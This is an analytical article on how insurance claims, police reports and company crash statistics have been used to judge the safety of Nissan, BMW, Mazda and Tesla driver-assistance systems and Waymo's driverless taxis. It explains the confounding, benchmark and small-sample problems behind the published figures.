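ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, adds lane centring to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Nissan sold it as an option on the most expensive version of the 2018 Rogue, a small SUV that already had adaptive cruise control and emergency braking, so HLDI could try to estimate what ProPILOT added to those features.

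Cars with ProPILOT had an estimated 12% fewer property damage liability claims and 43% fewer bodily injury liability claims than otherwise similar cars. HLDI wrote that early evidence indicated the system "is preventing crashes and reducing insurance losses", but cautioned that it might be too early to credit the lane centring.

The study covered 462,235 insured vehicle years, but only about 2% of them belonged to cars with ProPILOT, so those percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for property damage liability ran from 23% fewer claims to 1% more, and for bodily injury liability from 70% fewer to 10% more. Of the five coverages, only personal injury protection, which pays for injuries to people in the insured car in no-fault states, showed a statistically significant reduction in overall claim frequency. HLDI estimated 15 effects for ProPILOT, including effects on claim costs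 and on subgroups of injury claims. If ProPILOT had no effect and the 15 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still have been 54%.

The size of the reductions should also have raised doubts. Partial automation would be most likely to prevent rear-end crashes and unintentional lane departures on interstate highways, but Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, reports that these made up only 6% of American police-reported crashes in 2021. Liability claims cover a somewhat different mix of crashes, and some drivers use the system on other roads, but a 12% reduction is still hard to attribute to a feature that drivers switch on only some of the time.

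By 2020, HLDI was more cautious. Insurance-Canada.ca (2020) reported that cars with ProPILOT had just under 9,000 insured vehicle years of exposure, and quoted HLDI's Matt Moore calling the study "too small for us to be very confident in the numbers".

HLDI repeated the analysis in 2021 with another model year of Rogues, and the apparent benefit disappeared. IIHS reports that forward collision warning and emergency braking together reduced property damage liability claims by a significant 8%, but neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT reduced them further. Changes in collision claims were small for all the systems.

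### BMW's packages

HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) covered far more data, with 8.0 million insured vehicle years of BMW and Mini cars. BMW sold its front crash prevention features in four packages, each adding to the one before. The table gives the change in claim frequency relative to cars with none of these packages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Package | Collision | Property damage liability |
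|---|---|---|
| Forward collision and lane-departure warnings | +1% (−4 to +6) | +3% (−5 to +11) |
| Warnings and emergency braking | −7% (−9 to −5) | −13% (−16 to −10) |
| The above and adaptive cruise control | −7% (−14 to +1) | −25% (−35 to −13) |
| The above, lane centring and front cross-traffic alert | −9% (−11 to −6) | −25% (−29 to −21) |

Two conclusions seem to follow from the table, but neither is secure: that adaptive cruise control nearly doubles the benefit of emergency braking for property damage liability, and that lane centring adds nothing.

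The first has a flaw, which Cicchino found while examining how BMW's systems worked. Cars with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking, which combined a camera with radar and worked over a wider range of speeds. On some models, the basic version worked only up to 35 miles per hour. The analysis used one "emergency braking" variable for both versions, so nobody can tell how much of the extra benefit came from the cruise control.

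The second conclusion is uncertain because few cars had the third package. If we treat the estimates for the third and fourth packages as independent, the interval for the difference between them runs from about 15% fewer property damage liability claims to 16% more. The data show no sign that lane centring helps, but an effect of 5% in either direction would probably not have been detectable.

### Looking for a benefit on highways

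Another, more basic problem with using claims to test partial automation is that drivers use these systems mainly on highways, while many claims come from car parks and slow traffic. A real benefit on highways could therefore be too small to detect in the total number of claims.

Jessica Cicchino, who leads research at IIHS, used police reports to look for this hidden benefit. She studied the same generations of Nissan and BMW cars in 17 states between 2013 and 2022. She counted only crashes on interstates, freeways and expressways in which the study car rear-ended another vehicle or drifted out of its lane. She measured exposure in miles driven, which she estimated for each group of cars from odometer readings at title transfers, inspections and servicing. A regression adjusted for state, model year and the driver's age and sex.

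Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes per mile on these roads than Rogues without them. PARTS found the same reduction using a different measure of exposure, which supports the method.

ProPILOT appeared to reduce crashes further. Rogues with both ProPILOT and emergency braking had 26% fewer rear-end crashes than those with emergency braking alone. They also had 25% fewer lane-departure crashes than Rogues with only lane-departure warning and prevention, which nudges a drifting car back into its lane. Both results were borderline statistically significant.

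Cicchino ran the same comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers seldom use ProPILOT. Below 37 miles per hour, its lane centring works only when the car is following another vehicle. If ProPILOT caused the difference on highways, the difference on these slower roads should have been small. The table gives the rate ratios, where 1 means no difference and 0.74 means 26% fewer crashes.

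| Rogues with ProPILOT, compared with | Highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking alone (rear-end crashes) | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) |
| Lane-departure systems alone (lane departures) | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |

The apparent benefit was at least as large where the system was mostly off, so something else about these cars or their owners must explain much of it.

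Headlights are one possible explanation. Rogues of those years had headlights that IIHS rated poor unless the buyer chose a better package, and cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better ones. On highways in the dark, cars with ProPILOT had 43% fewer lane-departure crashes than those with only the lane-departure systems. Other IIHS research found about 15% fewer single-vehicle crashes at night with the better headlights. The 43% estimate is based on only 21 crashes among cars with ProPILOT, and its interval runs from 6% to 65%, so better headlights alone could account for it.

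Headlights are a poor explanation for the drop in rear-end crashes, because a driver can see the tail lights of the car ahead. Owners who paid for the option may have been more careful drivers, and they may also have driven more on highways. Cicchino knew only each group's total mileage, so if these owners drove less on slow roads, they would have had fewer crashes there whether or not they were safer. In that case the study would also have understated any benefit on highways. But to explain the whole 43% reduction in rear-end crashes on slow roads, they would have had to drive 43% fewer miles there, which seems too large a difference.

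For BMW, Cicchino left out rear-end crashes because of the difference in emergency braking. Cars with partial automation had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes on highways than cars with only the lane-departure systems, but the confidence interval ran from 32% fewer to 17% more.

### What a null result can rule out

Given the BMW interval, it is unlikely that having the system prevented more than about a third of lane-departure crashes on highways. The system's effect while it is on is much less certain, because Cicchino didn't know how often drivers used it. She cites a field test of Volvo's similar system, in which drivers had it on for an average of 8% to 20% of their highway miles, depending on the version.

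Suppose BMW owners used the system on 15% of highway miles, and crashes would otherwise have been spread evenly over all highway miles. If the system halved the risk of a lane-departure crash whenever it was on, it would reduce total lane-departure crashes by 7.5%, for a rate ratio of 0.925. If it doubled the risk, the ratio would be 1.15. The interval, 0.68 to 1.17, includes both values, so the study can't rule out either a large benefit or serious harm while the system is on.

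For this reason, Cicchino's conclusion that there is no convincing evidence of a safety benefit fits the data better than the stronger claim by IIHS president David Harkey that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". She also cites a University of Michigan comparison of GM cars with and without Super Cruise, GM's partial automation system, which found no meaningful difference in crash risk on highways. The Nissan and BMW systems in her study were all early designs, and newer ones may do better or worse.

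There is good reason not to assume a benefit, though, because other research that Cicchino reviews found that drivers using partial automation looked away from the road more often and for longer. Even a perfect system could prevent only a small share of all crashes, since the relevant types of crash on interstates make up 6% of the total and drivers use the system for only part of their interstate driving.

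### Mazda's claims became rarer but dearer

The evidence for crash avoidance features is much stronger. HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) compared six bundles of features across 11.3 million insured vehicle years. HLDI and IIHS announced the study in March 2026. The table gives changes in claim frequency and in total payments per insured vehicle year, relative to cars without a bundle.

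| Bundle | Collision claims | Collision payments | Property damage claims | Property damage payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: emergency braking and forward collision warning | −3% | about 0 | −13% | −10% |
| B: A, adaptive cruise control, lane-departure warning and high-beam assist | −4% | +2% | −16% | −14% |
| C: B and lane-departure prevention | −5% | −3% | −19% | −21% |
| D: C, with newer emergency braking that detects pedestrians | −16% | −14% | −30% | −33% |
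| E: D and an alert for tired or distracted drivers | −13% | −14% | −23% | −27% |
| F: E and automatic braking in reverse | −17% | −11% | −39% | −37% |

All the reductions in claims and in property damage payments were statistically significant. For collision payments, only the 3% reduction for Bundle C was.

Bundle A cut collision claims by 3%, but the average claim cost 4% more, so insurers paid about as much as before. The average rose partly because a minor crash can now damage expensive sensors, but it can rise even if no repair becomes more expensive.

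Suppose a group of cars has 60 small claims a year at $2,000 each and 40 large ones at $10,000 each. The total cost is $520,000, or $5,200 per claim. A braking system then prevents half of the small crashes and a tenth of the large ones, leaving 30 small claims and 36 large ones. The total cost falls by 19% to $420,000, while the average claim rises by 22% to about $6,360. Someone who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that the system had made crashes worse.

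This change in the mix explains only part of the higher average. Removing small claims raises the average but can't make large claims more common, and HLDI found that collision claims in the most expensive tenth became more frequent with Bundles A, B and C. HLDI suggests that these early systems did little to prevent high-speed crashes and made the cars more expensive to repair or replace. The newer bundles reduced expensive claims too.

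The ProPILOT study shows another way that claim costs can mislead. Collision claims of $12,000 or more averaged 25% higher for Rogues with emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and ProPILOT than for Rogues with none of them. Nissan had put these features on its most expensive versions first, so the insurer paid more when one of these cars was written off.

The differences between successive bundles don't measure the effect of each added feature, because Mazda was also improving the old features. With Bundle D, for instance, the reduction in property damage liability claims grew from 19% to 30%. The added pedestrian detection can't explain much of that increase, since hitting a pedestrian rarely damages another person's car. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) suggests that the newer braking was also better at avoiding vehicles. It attributes the gain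 with Bundle F to braking in reverse, which it says prevents many of the car-park bumps that make up most claims.

The later estimates are also much less precise because few newer Mazdas lack these features, the same problem that led PARTS to extrapolate. For collision claims, the 95% interval runs from 1.5% to 3.7% fewer for Bundle A and from 7% to 25% fewer for Bundle D, even though Bundle D had more than twice the exposure.

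The regression for collision claims estimates that a 2019 Mazda3 sedan without a bundle would have had 21% more claims than the 2018 model without one, and that Bundle D reduces claims by 16%. The 2019 car with Bundle D therefore has about the same expected claim frequency as the 2018 car with no bundle. The 21% may be right, since Mazda could have changed the car in other ways. But newer braking became standard in 2019, so there are few comparison cars to check it against, and the estimated 16% reduction depends on it.

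### Who buys the option

People who pay for extra features may differ from those who don't in ways that age, sex and marital status fail to capture. The Mazda study gives a rough indication of how much this could matter. Cars that displayed recognised traffic signs to the driver had 6% more property damage liability claims than comparable cars without the feature, which was statistically significant. Showing drivers the speed limit seems unlikely to cause crashes, so chance or some unrecorded difference between the cars or their owners is a more plausible explanation.

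The same doubt applies to unexpected benefits. Mazdas with a heads-up display, which projects the speed and other information onto the windscreen, had 3% to 9% fewer claims under every type of coverage. HLDI suggests that drivers benefit from glancing down less often, which may be true, but the effect is about the same size as the implausible one for traffic signs. The 13% to 39% reductions in property damage liability claims for the bundles are harder to dismiss, especially since police records also show a large effect for emergency braking.

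### What never becomes a claim

Collision coverage has a deductible, the part of a repair bill that the owner pays, so an owner with a $1,000 deductible has no reason to claim for a $700 dent. After adjustment for the other factors, Mazda owners with deductibles above $1,000 filed 38% fewer collision claims than those with deductibles of $251 to $500, although more cautious drivers may also choose higher deductibles.

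A reduction in claims can overstate or understate the number of crashes prevented, because owners don't file claims for damage that costs less than their deductible. If emergency braking turns a $1,500 dent into a $400 scrape, an owner with a $500 deductible won't file a claim, and the crash will appear to have been prevented. If it prevents the $400 scrape entirely, the number of claims won't change. HLDI adjusts for the size of the deductible, but that can't add unreported crashes to the data.

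Claims also don't show whether a feature was on, so HLDI estimates the effect of having the feature, whether or not drivers use it. This matters little for emergency braking, which most drivers leave on, but a great deal for partial automation. Claims don't record the type of road either, so Cicchino needed police reports to establish it.

Errors in the carmakers' lists could also hide benefits. HLDI assumes that any BMW or Mazda missing from the maker's list of equipped cars has none of the features. If some of those cars do have them, the equipped and unequipped groups become more alike and the estimated effect shrinks.

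Despite these limitations, claims data cover a very large number of cars and include crashes too minor to appear in police reports. Insurers also have their own reason, unrelated to research, to record each payment accurately.

### A software upgrade against theft

A software update can add a feature to cars people already own, which avoids bias from who chose to buy it. After a wave of thefts, Hyundai and Kia began offering a software upgrade in February 2023 for cars sold without electronic immobilisers, the devices that stop an engine from starting without the right key. In August 2024, CollisionWeek reported HLDI's finding that the upgrade had cut theft rates by more than half.

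Claims data are much better suited to measuring the upgrade's effect on theft than the effect of partial automation. Theft is a distinct kind of loss, so unrelated crashes don't dilute the effect, and an analyst can in principle compare the same cars before and after the upgrade. But owners still have to get it installed, and those who do so promptly may also park more carefully. Thieves could also give up on an upgraded car and steal one without the upgrade instead, which would raise thefts in the comparison group and make the upgrade look more effective than it would if every car had it.

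An analyst studying driver-assistance updates has to know when each car received the software, even though the updates don't cause other cars to crash more in this way. HLDI lacked that information when it compared Tesla claims before and after Autopilot arrived.

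## Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving crash rates

Autosteer, the part of Tesla's Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane, arrived in 2015 as a software update for cars that already had the necessary hardware. Many owners therefore drove the same car first without the feature and then with it. The update resembled a natural experiment because cars, owners and commutes stayed largely the same. IoT World Today (2017) overstated the resemblance by calling it "a perfect before-and-after comparison", since owners had to pay for the upgrade and so partly chose when they got Autosteer.

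### The 40% claim

In May 2016, a driver in Florida died when a Tesla on Autopilot ran into a tractor-trailer. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. It also reported that the rate of airbag-deployment crashes per mile fell by almost 40% after Autosteer was installed. According to Electrek, the published rates were 1.3 crashes per million miles before installation and 0.8 after.

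NHTSA did not publish the counts behind those rates. Quality Control Systems, a data analysis company in Maryland, asked for them in February 2017, sued, and received them in November 2018. Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) reproduces the calculation:

before: 86 deployments ÷ 64.8 million miles = 1.33 per million miles

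after: 192 deployments ÷ 235.9 million miles = 0.81 per million miles

That is a fall of 39%, too large to put down to chance with this many crashes. The trouble was in the miles.

### Miles that nobody counted

To separate each car's driving before Autosteer from its driving after, NHTSA needed the odometer reading when Autosteer was installed. Tesla instead supplied the last reading before installation and the first reading after it. For most cars, the two readings didn't match or at least one was missing.

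If a car's last odometer reading before installation was 2,000 miles and its first reading afterwards was 12,000, NHTSA counted the first 2,000 miles as "before" and the miles after 12,000 as "after". It left out the 10,000 miles in between but still counted any airbag deployment that happened during them. The table shows how the cars divided, excluding 135 with other gaps in their records.

| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Deployments before | Miles before | Deployments after | Miles after |
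|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and they match | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only the reading after | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |

Eighteen of the 86 "before" deployments happened in cars for which NHTSA counted no "before" miles. Those crashes raised the "before" rate without adding any miles to its denominator. If we drop the two groups with no "before" miles, the 39% fall shrinks to 11%.

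The cars with a gap between readings still distort that 11%. They drove about 59 million uncounted miles, 2.6 times the mileage NHTSA counted as "before" for the same cars. If half of those miles were driven before installation and half after, the crash rate would have risen by 4% after installation. An even split is only a guess, but the data can't support a claim of a 40% reduction when such a guess determines whether the crash rate rose or fell.

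### The cars with complete records

For the 5,714 cars whose readings matched, the mileage at installation is known. Their crash rate rose from 0.76 airbag deployments per million miles before installation to 1.21 after, an increase of 59%. This figure deserves as much suspicion as NHTSA's, though critics of Autopilot could easily cite it.

This estimate rests on 96 crashes, and a rough 95% interval runs from 4% higher to 143% higher. The cars with complete records are only 13% of the total, and nobody outside Tesla knows why their records were complete when most were not. The cars with neither reading, which NHTSA assumed had left the factory with Autosteer, had 0.77 airbag deployments per million miles, almost the same rate as the complete-record cars before installation. Hackaday, a technology site, asks why Autosteer would make cars so much more dangerous when owners added it later but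 not when it came with the car. Early adopters may have taken more risks with a new feature, or the data may be bad.

A regression by Quality Control Systems Corp. gives another reason for doubt. It treated each car's driving before and after Autosteer installation as separate observations and found that Autosteer multiplied the odds of an airbag deployment by 2.4, with mileage held constant. But the coefficient on mileage had the wrong sign, implying that cars driven further were less likely to have had a deployment. This may be because a serious crash takes a car off the road, so cars that crash cover fewer miles, or because the mileage data are wrong.

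The odd coefficient also inflates the 2.4. These cars covered more miles after installation than before, which in this model predicts fewer crashes, so the model attributes more of the increase to Autosteer. The plain 59% is more believable.

The "before" period also looks too safe because a car wrecked before the update never received Autosteer and so never entered the data. This is the immortal time problem again. Of the 86 cars with an airbag deployment before installation, 83 were still in service afterwards. Either few of those crashes destroyed the car, or the destroyed cars are missing from the data.

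Neither analysis can show whether Autosteer prevented or caused crashes. Both count all miles after installation, whether or not the system was on, so at best they estimate the effect of having Autosteer rather than using it. Some of the "before" miles also predate Tesla's automatic emergency braking, which could have reduced crashes independently of Autosteer. A difference-in-differences analysis might have helped separate the two effects by using cars of the same models and years sold without Autopilot as a comparison group, but NHTSA asked Tesla only about cars with Autopilot.

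By May 2018, NHTSA was calling its comparison "cursory" and saying it had not assessed Autosteer's effectiveness, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla responded to the reanalysis by noting that the data covered only about 0.5% of the miles its cars had driven by 2019. The objection is fair, since the data were dated, but it applies equally to the 40% figure, which Tesla had publicly cited the year before.

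Insurance claims data were inconclusive. HLDI's 2018 study of the Model S, which Quality Control Systems Corp. cites, found 13% fewer collision claims with Autopilot enabled and no significant change in property damage liability or any of the three types of injury claim. A steering system might produce this pattern, because a car that drifts into a barrier often damages only itself. But 13%, like the early ProPILOT estimate, is a large reduction for a feature that drivers use only some of the time.

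### Tesla's quarterly reports

In 2018 Tesla began publishing crash rates that separated miles with Autopilot on from other miles. These rates reflect whether drivers were using Autopilot, rather than just whether their cars had it, but the comparison is confounded by road type. Goodall's adjustment for road type reduced Autopilot's apparent benefit from 43% to 10%, averaged over 11 quarters. In individual quarters, the adjusted Autopilot rate ranged from 32% below the rate for cars using only active safety features to 9% above it. Tesla didn't publish the number of crashes, so nobody can tell how much of that variation was due to chance.

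Goodall also adjusted for age. In a survey of Tesla owners, only 0.7% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed American drivers, and drivers that young crash about twice as often per mile as the average. Reweighting to the national mix of ages raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. This matters for comparisons with the national average but barely affects the comparison of Autopilot with manual driving, because it raises both rates.

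In January 2023 Tesla revised its past figures, saying that it had found double-counted events, invalid mileage records and crashes in which no restraint had deployed. It also merged its two categories of manual driving, with and without active safety features. For the first quarter of 2021, these changes took Autopilot's crash rate from 51% below the manual rate to 79% below it. Tesla originally reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 without it but with active safety features. The revised figures were 21.6 with Autopilot and 101.6 without it.

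Goodall found this hard to explain. Drivers seldom turn safety features off, and Tesla's emergency braking turns on automatically at the start of every drive. The merged rate should therefore have stayed close to the old rate with those features active, but it nearly matched the old rate without them. Tesla may have defined "active" in an unusual way or left out some driving.

### Full Self-Driving and the ninefold claim

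Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, extends assisted driving to city streets, including turns and traffic lights, but the driver must still supervise it. In 2025 Tesla's finance chief and its board chair said that cars using it were 10 times safer. The figures at the time combined FSD with Autopilot, which is used mostly on highways. Fortune (2026) reports one crash per 6.36 million miles with "Autopilot technology" in the third quarter of 2025. In November 2025 Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation, and the claim fell to seven times. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of the company, reports that the claim has since risen to nine times.

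A "major collision" in these reports is one that deploys an airbag or another single-use restraint. Tesla attributes it to FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before the collision. The benchmark is an estimated US average, calculated by dividing all miles driven in the country by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed away.

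Tesla also publishes a comparison within its own fleet, which gives a much smaller ratio of 2.5. In July 2026, its American cars went 5.5 million miles per major collision with FSD on and 2.2 million when driven manually with active safety features, according to *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The gap between 2.5 and nine must come from Teslas, their owners or the benchmark, not from switching FSD on.

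### What is wrong with the benchmark

In May 2026, Reuters published an investigation of these statistics, which Carrier Management (2026) reprints in full. Eleven traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's method, and ten called the result misleading marketing. In June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised much the same objections in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

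The largest measured error comes from comparing Tesla crashes that set off an airbag with national crashes that required a tow truck. Many crashes disable a car without setting off an airbag, so the national count includes milder crashes than Tesla's does. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the older tenfold comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both Tesla and the national count, and the ratio fell to about three.

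Tesla defends its choice by arguing that towed-vehicle crashes are the closest in severity to the crashes it tracks. The main alternative, a national sample of all police-reported crashes, consists largely of property-damage crashes. This is a good reason to prefer one federal database over the other, but it doesn't explain why Tesla used every crash in that database when the same data identify the crashes in which airbags deployed.

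The average American vehicle is also much older than the average Tesla (12.8 years against 4.1), so many vehicles in the benchmark lack automatic emergency braking and other features that nearly every carmaker now fits. But Tesla's own figures suggest that technology doesn't explain the whole difference. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that manually driven Teslas built before 2014, which have no active safety features, went 776,000 miles per major collision on non-highway roads, about 50% farther than the American average of 505,000. Their owners may be better drivers or live in safer places, or Tesla may be missing crashes.

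The five-second window is harder to judge. NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers into trouble and the driver takes over eight seconds before the impact, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. In the comparison within Tesla's fleet, this both lowers the crash rate for FSD and raises the rate for manual driving. Tesla says five seconds gives a driver enough time to notice a hazard and take control. Koopman replies that drivers can need much longer when a danger is unexpected.

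There is a little evidence on how much this matters. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 55 Autopilot crashes in which drivers seemed to have accidentally switched off the system's steering. In 43 of them, the crash followed within five seconds, so a five-second rule might miss the other 12, about a fifth. These crashes are of one unusual type and involved an older system. A 30-second window would wrongly count against FSD some mistakes that drivers made after taking over. Tesla has the data to publish the rate under both windows, which would show whether the choice matters.

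The last objection is a case of detection bias. Tesla learns of a crash when the car transmits a report, which requires a mobile signal and an antenna that survived the crash. The national benchmark is based on police reports, which require neither. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla's telemetry had missed, some of them severe, and Koopman knows of several fatal ones for which Tesla says it received no data.

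Tesla acknowledges gaps in its data and notes that the benchmark has gaps too. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. That would make the American average look too safe and understate Tesla's advantage, though people are presumably more likely to report a crash when a car has to be towed. For comparisons within Tesla's fleet, crashes missing from Tesla's data matter only if they are more common with FSD on than off. They could be, if a larger share of driving with FSD on happens at high speed or far from a cell tower.

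Tesla did not answer Reuters' questions. NHTSA referred questions about the safety claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment. The senators had asked for answers by 6 July, and NHTSA said it had received their letter and was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026).

### Europe

The Netherlands approved FSD in April 2026, and other European countries followed. Stan (2026) reported in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* that Tesla had shown its American statistics to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands. The Dutch vehicle authority denied that Tesla had misled it, according to *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (NL Times, 2026).

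By late July, Tesla had data from five European countries and claimed that FSD was 5.2 times safer than manual driving. IT之家 reports that FSD had covered 41.9 million kilometres on motorways without a major collision, which Tesla presented as 8.5 times safer than manual driving with active safety features. Zero collisions would give an infinite ratio, so Tesla must have used some convention to get 8.5, perhaps counting the zero as one.

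On other roads there were 6 collisions in 23.8 million kilometres, which Tesla presented as 2.8 times safer. With so few collisions, the data are consistent with a ratio anywhere from about 1.3 to 7.6. mobiFlip's *Tesla legt neue Sicherheitsdaten zu FSD in Europa vor* (2026) reports that the overall claim had fallen to 4.1 times by September, but the numbers are too small for the drop to mean much.

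Tesla also reported that emergency braking intervened 13.4 times less often with FSD on, and that hard braking was 7.1 times less frequent. These surrogate outcomes are hard to interpret because a system can score well on them either by braking smoothly or by failing to brake when it should.

A Belgian figure that circulated in September is even weaker evidence. Matta's *150 vs. 1* reports one collision with FSD and 150 in manually driven Teslas, all off the motorway. The collision rates would be equal if FSD had covered 1 in every 151 of those kilometres, and its share was probably small because Belgium had only just approved the system.

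### Crash counts without mileage

Critics of Tesla have the same difficulty when they use NHTSA's crash reports. Lambert (2026) counts 236 crashes of Teslas using driver assistance in July 2026, 4 of them fatal, in *Tesla's record month*. Hill and Parkinson (2026) identify three more fatal crashes from later filings in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. We would expect a record count from a system whose use is growing quickly, whether or not it is getting safer. Mileage data would show whether the crash rate is falling, but the reporting order doesn't require it.

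Motorhead argues that crashes are rising faster than miles driven. Airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance rose 160% on highways and 186% on other roads in the first nine months of 2026, compared with a year earlier. Part of any increase in crashes per mile would come from a change in where people drive, since the share of FSD miles off the highway has grown from 36% to 42%. In Tesla's benchmark, the crash rate off the highway is about three times the highway rate. At that ratio, the shift alone would raise crashes per mile by roughly 7%, so a much steeper rise would need another explanation.

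Tesla also redacts details of its reports as confidential business information, and the senators say it is the only company that does so regularly. They want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, fleet size and road type. The agency has described the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a basis for comparing companies. The order may work well enough for detecting defects, but the safety claims in Tesla's advertising are about crash rates, which can't be calculated without mileage.

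### When drivers switch it off

The remaining comparison, which Tesla calls the most direct and statistically valid, is between its own cars with FSD on and its own cars under manual control. This avoids most of the objections to the national benchmark, because the crash definition and telemetry are the same for both groups and the cars are much more alike. However, the two groups don't contain the same people, and owners who pay for FSD may differ from those who don't.

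Even if Tesla fixed that too and compared each driver only with themselves, the driver would still decide when to use the system, so the mix of easy and hard miles could distort the comparison just as the mix of highway and city miles does. Suppose low sun or roadworks make a tenth of a driver's miles ten times as dangerous as the rest, and the driver uses FSD for half of the easy miles but only a twentieth of the hard ones. Even if FSD had no effect on safety, the car would go 2.3 times as far between crashes with it on as with it off, which is close to Tesla's ratio of 2.5.

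The tenfold difference is invented, but researchers told Reuters that drivers do often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic, and Koopman cites reports that FSD turns itself off in sun glare. Separating highways from other roads, as Tesla does, removes only part of this bias, because both have glare and roadworks. The bias can also run the other way if people turn FSD on when they are tired or drunk, because FSD is then used for some of the most dangerous miles. Koopman mentions ample anecdotes about drunk drivers doing this.

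Tesla's published figures don't show whether FSD is safer or more dangerous than manual driving. For a better test, Tesla could give a random selection of owners a free month of FSD and compare all their crashes, with the system on or off, with those of owners who did not get the offer. The effect would be diluted because owners would not use FSD for all their driving, but Tesla's manually driven American fleet alone covers more than 30 billion miles a year, so even a diluted effect might be detectable. Waymo's driverless cars, whose mileage the company publishes, avoid this selection problem because no human driver takes over for the easier or harder miles.

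## Waymo's driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. No ordinary drivers use the same cars for the same trips, so the counterfactual has to come entirely from an external benchmark. The calculation is short:

expected crashes = human crash rate × Waymo's miles

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes ÷ expected crashes)

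Nearly all the difficulty lies in choosing the human crash rate.

### Building the benchmark

The benchmark has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A Waymo that collides with another car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous against a benchmark of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo gives this example as a warning to researchers, because agencies usually publish the number of crashes. For 2022, American police reported 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

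The human miles should also come from similar places. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo standardises the human crash rate to its own mix of streets. It starts with county crash rates, leaves out freeways and weights each area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

Unreported crashes are harder to account for. People often don't report a crash because they want to avoid a higher insurance premium, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes and more than half of crashes with only property damage are not reported to the police. Waymo, by contrast, had to report even trivial contact to NHTSA until the rules changed in June 2025. In 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less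 than 1 mile per hour.

To account for human crashes that are not reported to police, an analyst can either raise the human count or remove minor crashes from Waymo's. Waymo raises the human count for injury crashes. It uses a national estimate that 68% of these crashes are reported, and dividing by 0.68 raises the human rate by 47%. Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

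### The Swiss Re claims study

Insurance claims provide a benchmark that doesn't depend on police reports. Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) gives these results:

| Type of claim | Waymo's claims | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Reduction compared with newer cars |
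|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 90% |

The human rates come from more than 500,000 claims over more than 200 billion miles and are calibrated by zip code to reflect the areas where Waymo operates. Over 25.3 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have 78 property damage claims, or about 3.1 per million miles, and 26 injury claims, or about 1.0 per million.

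The human benchmark uses so much data that chance has little effect on it, but the mileage could still be wrong. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) points out that an earlier Swiss Re study of Waymo used estimates of how far insured people drove in a year, and that these may be inaccurate. If the larger study did the same, its percentages are less exact than they appear. But the difference in property damage claims would disappear only if people had driven almost nine times as far as Swiss Re estimated.

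Comparing Waymo's fleet with the average American car has the same problem as Tesla's national benchmark, because Waymo's cars are much newer. Swiss Re therefore calculated a second benchmark for cars from model years 2018 to 2021, with features such as automatic emergency braking. With this benchmark, the expected claims fall to roughly 64 and 20, so newer cars explain only a small part of the difference.

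Small counts are the main source of statistical uncertainty. If claims arrive independently at a constant rate, the 9 property damage claims are consistent with an underlying average of about 4 to 17, and the 2 bodily injury claims with 0.2 to 7. Compared with the expected claims, these ranges imply a reduction of 78% to 95% for property damage and 72% to 99% for bodily injury. Both injury claims were still open when Waymo announced the results, and people can file a claim long after a crash. Two more injury claims would have lowered the 92% reduction to 85%.

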